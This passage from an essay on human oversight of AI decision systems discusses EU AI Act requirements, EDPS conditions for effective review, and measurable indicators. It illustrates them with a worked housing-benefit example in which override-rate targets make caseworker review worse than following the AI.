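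Even if reviewers catch few errors, they may be worth keeping, partly because they let people contest decisions. Someone who has lost a benefit can tell a caseworker about an illness that no database records. This gives the reviewer independent information, so appeals may also improve accuracy. But they help only those who appeal. If 10% of wrongly refused applicants appeal and reviewers reverse 80% of those refusals, the office corrects only 8% of its wrong refusals.

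Many people also feel that it is degrading for a machine to decide something important about them when no person has considered their situation, however accurate the machine is. But a caseworker who approves a refusal in 20 seconds hasn't considered the applicant's situation either. If having a person properly consider each case leads to more wrong decisions, some applicants might reasonably prefer the machine.

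A third reason is that someone should be answerable for the result. Writing about software security in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) argues that even with good automatic checks, people still have to decide what a system is supposed to do, answer for what it does, and be able to stop it. None of this requires them to approve individual actions. He assigns these tasks mainly to a senior "accountable owner", separate from the operator who approves actions. That would also reduce the problem Elish describes, because responsibility would rest with someone who has the power to change or withdraw the system.

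Accuracy is hard even to define in some fields. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the only way to assess the outcome of a legal procedure is another legal procedure. A court can check a claimed debt against documents, but no document shows what a fair criminal sentence would be. A fair hearing is therefore part of what makes the decision acceptable, and the share of errors that reviewers catch doesn't measure whether the hearing was fair.

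These are good reasons to involve people, but they don't justify telling the public that reviewers will catch the machine's mistakes. They may also support a different arrangement, such as a thorough hearing for everyone who appeals instead of a brief check of every case.

Better design may help with both purposes. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or the AI's known weaknesses, and they wanted a clear role and contact with other reviewers. The workshops produced ideas for better interfaces but didn't test whether these would help people catch more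 errors.

### From conditions to measurements

The EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers need a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, agency (the freedom to override the system in practice), and intentions that fit the role. The list is based on one by Sterz and colleagues, but replaces self-control with agency. The EDPS also recommends enough time for review, training with examples of the system's failures, and regular external audits.

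Reviewers' good intentions may be the hardest condition to secure. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests first. Such reviewers might let through errors that harm applicants while catching those that cost the company money.

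All four conditions concern what reviewers have or want, so an organisation could meet them without knowing how many errors its reviewers catch. The EDPS therefore also calls for standard measures of performance. Ghanem proposes indicators, which correspond roughly to the conditions as follows.

| EDPS condition | Related indicator | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Means of intervening | Time taken to stop the system in a drill | Whether anyone would notice the need to stop it |
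| Relevant information | Missing fields in decision records | Whether the reviewer read the information |
| Agency | Override rate compared with the AI's known error rate | Whether reviewers override the right outputs |
| Fitting intentions | Reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest | What reviewers care about in practice |

Ghanem also suggests comparing review time with the time available and measuring the catch rate on seeded errors with and without the machine's help. Comparing the time spent on review with the time a competent person needs is more useful, since having plenty of time doesn't mean a reviewer used it.

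He argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing, but this is true only over enough cases. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer has a 37% chance of seeing no errors in 100 outputs, but almost no chance of seeing none in 1,000. High agreement is also ambiguous. According to the EDPS, an audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of Viogén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases.

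### A benefits office that follows the rules

Suppose a city uses AI to recommend whether to grant housing benefit. It receives 10,000 applications a month, and 4% of the recommendations are wrong. Five qualified caseworkers, trained in the system's limits and in automation bias, review every recommendation. Their screens show the AI's reasons, a button to override the recommendation and another to stop the system. A written policy promises not to penalize caseworkers for overriding the AI. The city and its supplier can mark every item listed in Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act as done.

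A proper check takes 12 minutes, because the caseworker has to open the applicant's documents. Each caseworker has 2,000 applications a month, so checking them all properly would take 400 hours. The caseworkers spend about 70 seconds per application, long enough to read the AI's summary. Their managers worry about rubber-stamping, so they have told the caseworkers that auditors expect an override rate close to the AI's error rate. The caseworkers respond by overriding applications that look unusual.

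In one month, they override 400 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong and 380 are right. Another 380 wrong recommendations go through, so the city ends up with 760 wrong decisions, compared with 400 if it had followed the AI every time.

| Indicator | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate against known error rate | 4% against 4% | Review is working |
| Review time against time needed | 70 seconds against 12 minutes | Review may be superficial |
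| Catch rate on planted errors | 10 of 200 (5%) | Reviewers catch almost nothing |
| False override rate on correct recommendations | 4% | Reviewers can hardly tell right from wrong |

The override rate looks perfect because the managers turned it into a target. Review time is an easy early warning to collect, but an experienced caseworker may spot some errors in a minute, and the managers could improve the figure by making staff wait before they click. The catch rate on planted errors shows the failure directly. Staff caught 10 of 200, so the true rate is probably between 3% and 9%, provided the planted errors resemble real ones. The false override rate shows that review is making things worse.

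Whether the city and its supplier have broken the law depends on how courts interpret "effectively". If giving people the listed abilities is enough, the city and supplier may have complied. On Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, they probably haven't, and the planted errors would provide the kind of evidence that regulators otherwise lack.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the best approach, but they doubt that legislators would impose the cost on every high-risk system. In this example, reviewing 200 planted applications at the usual speed would take the caseworkers about four hours a month in total. Someone would also have to prepare realistic errors and make sure none affected a real applicant.
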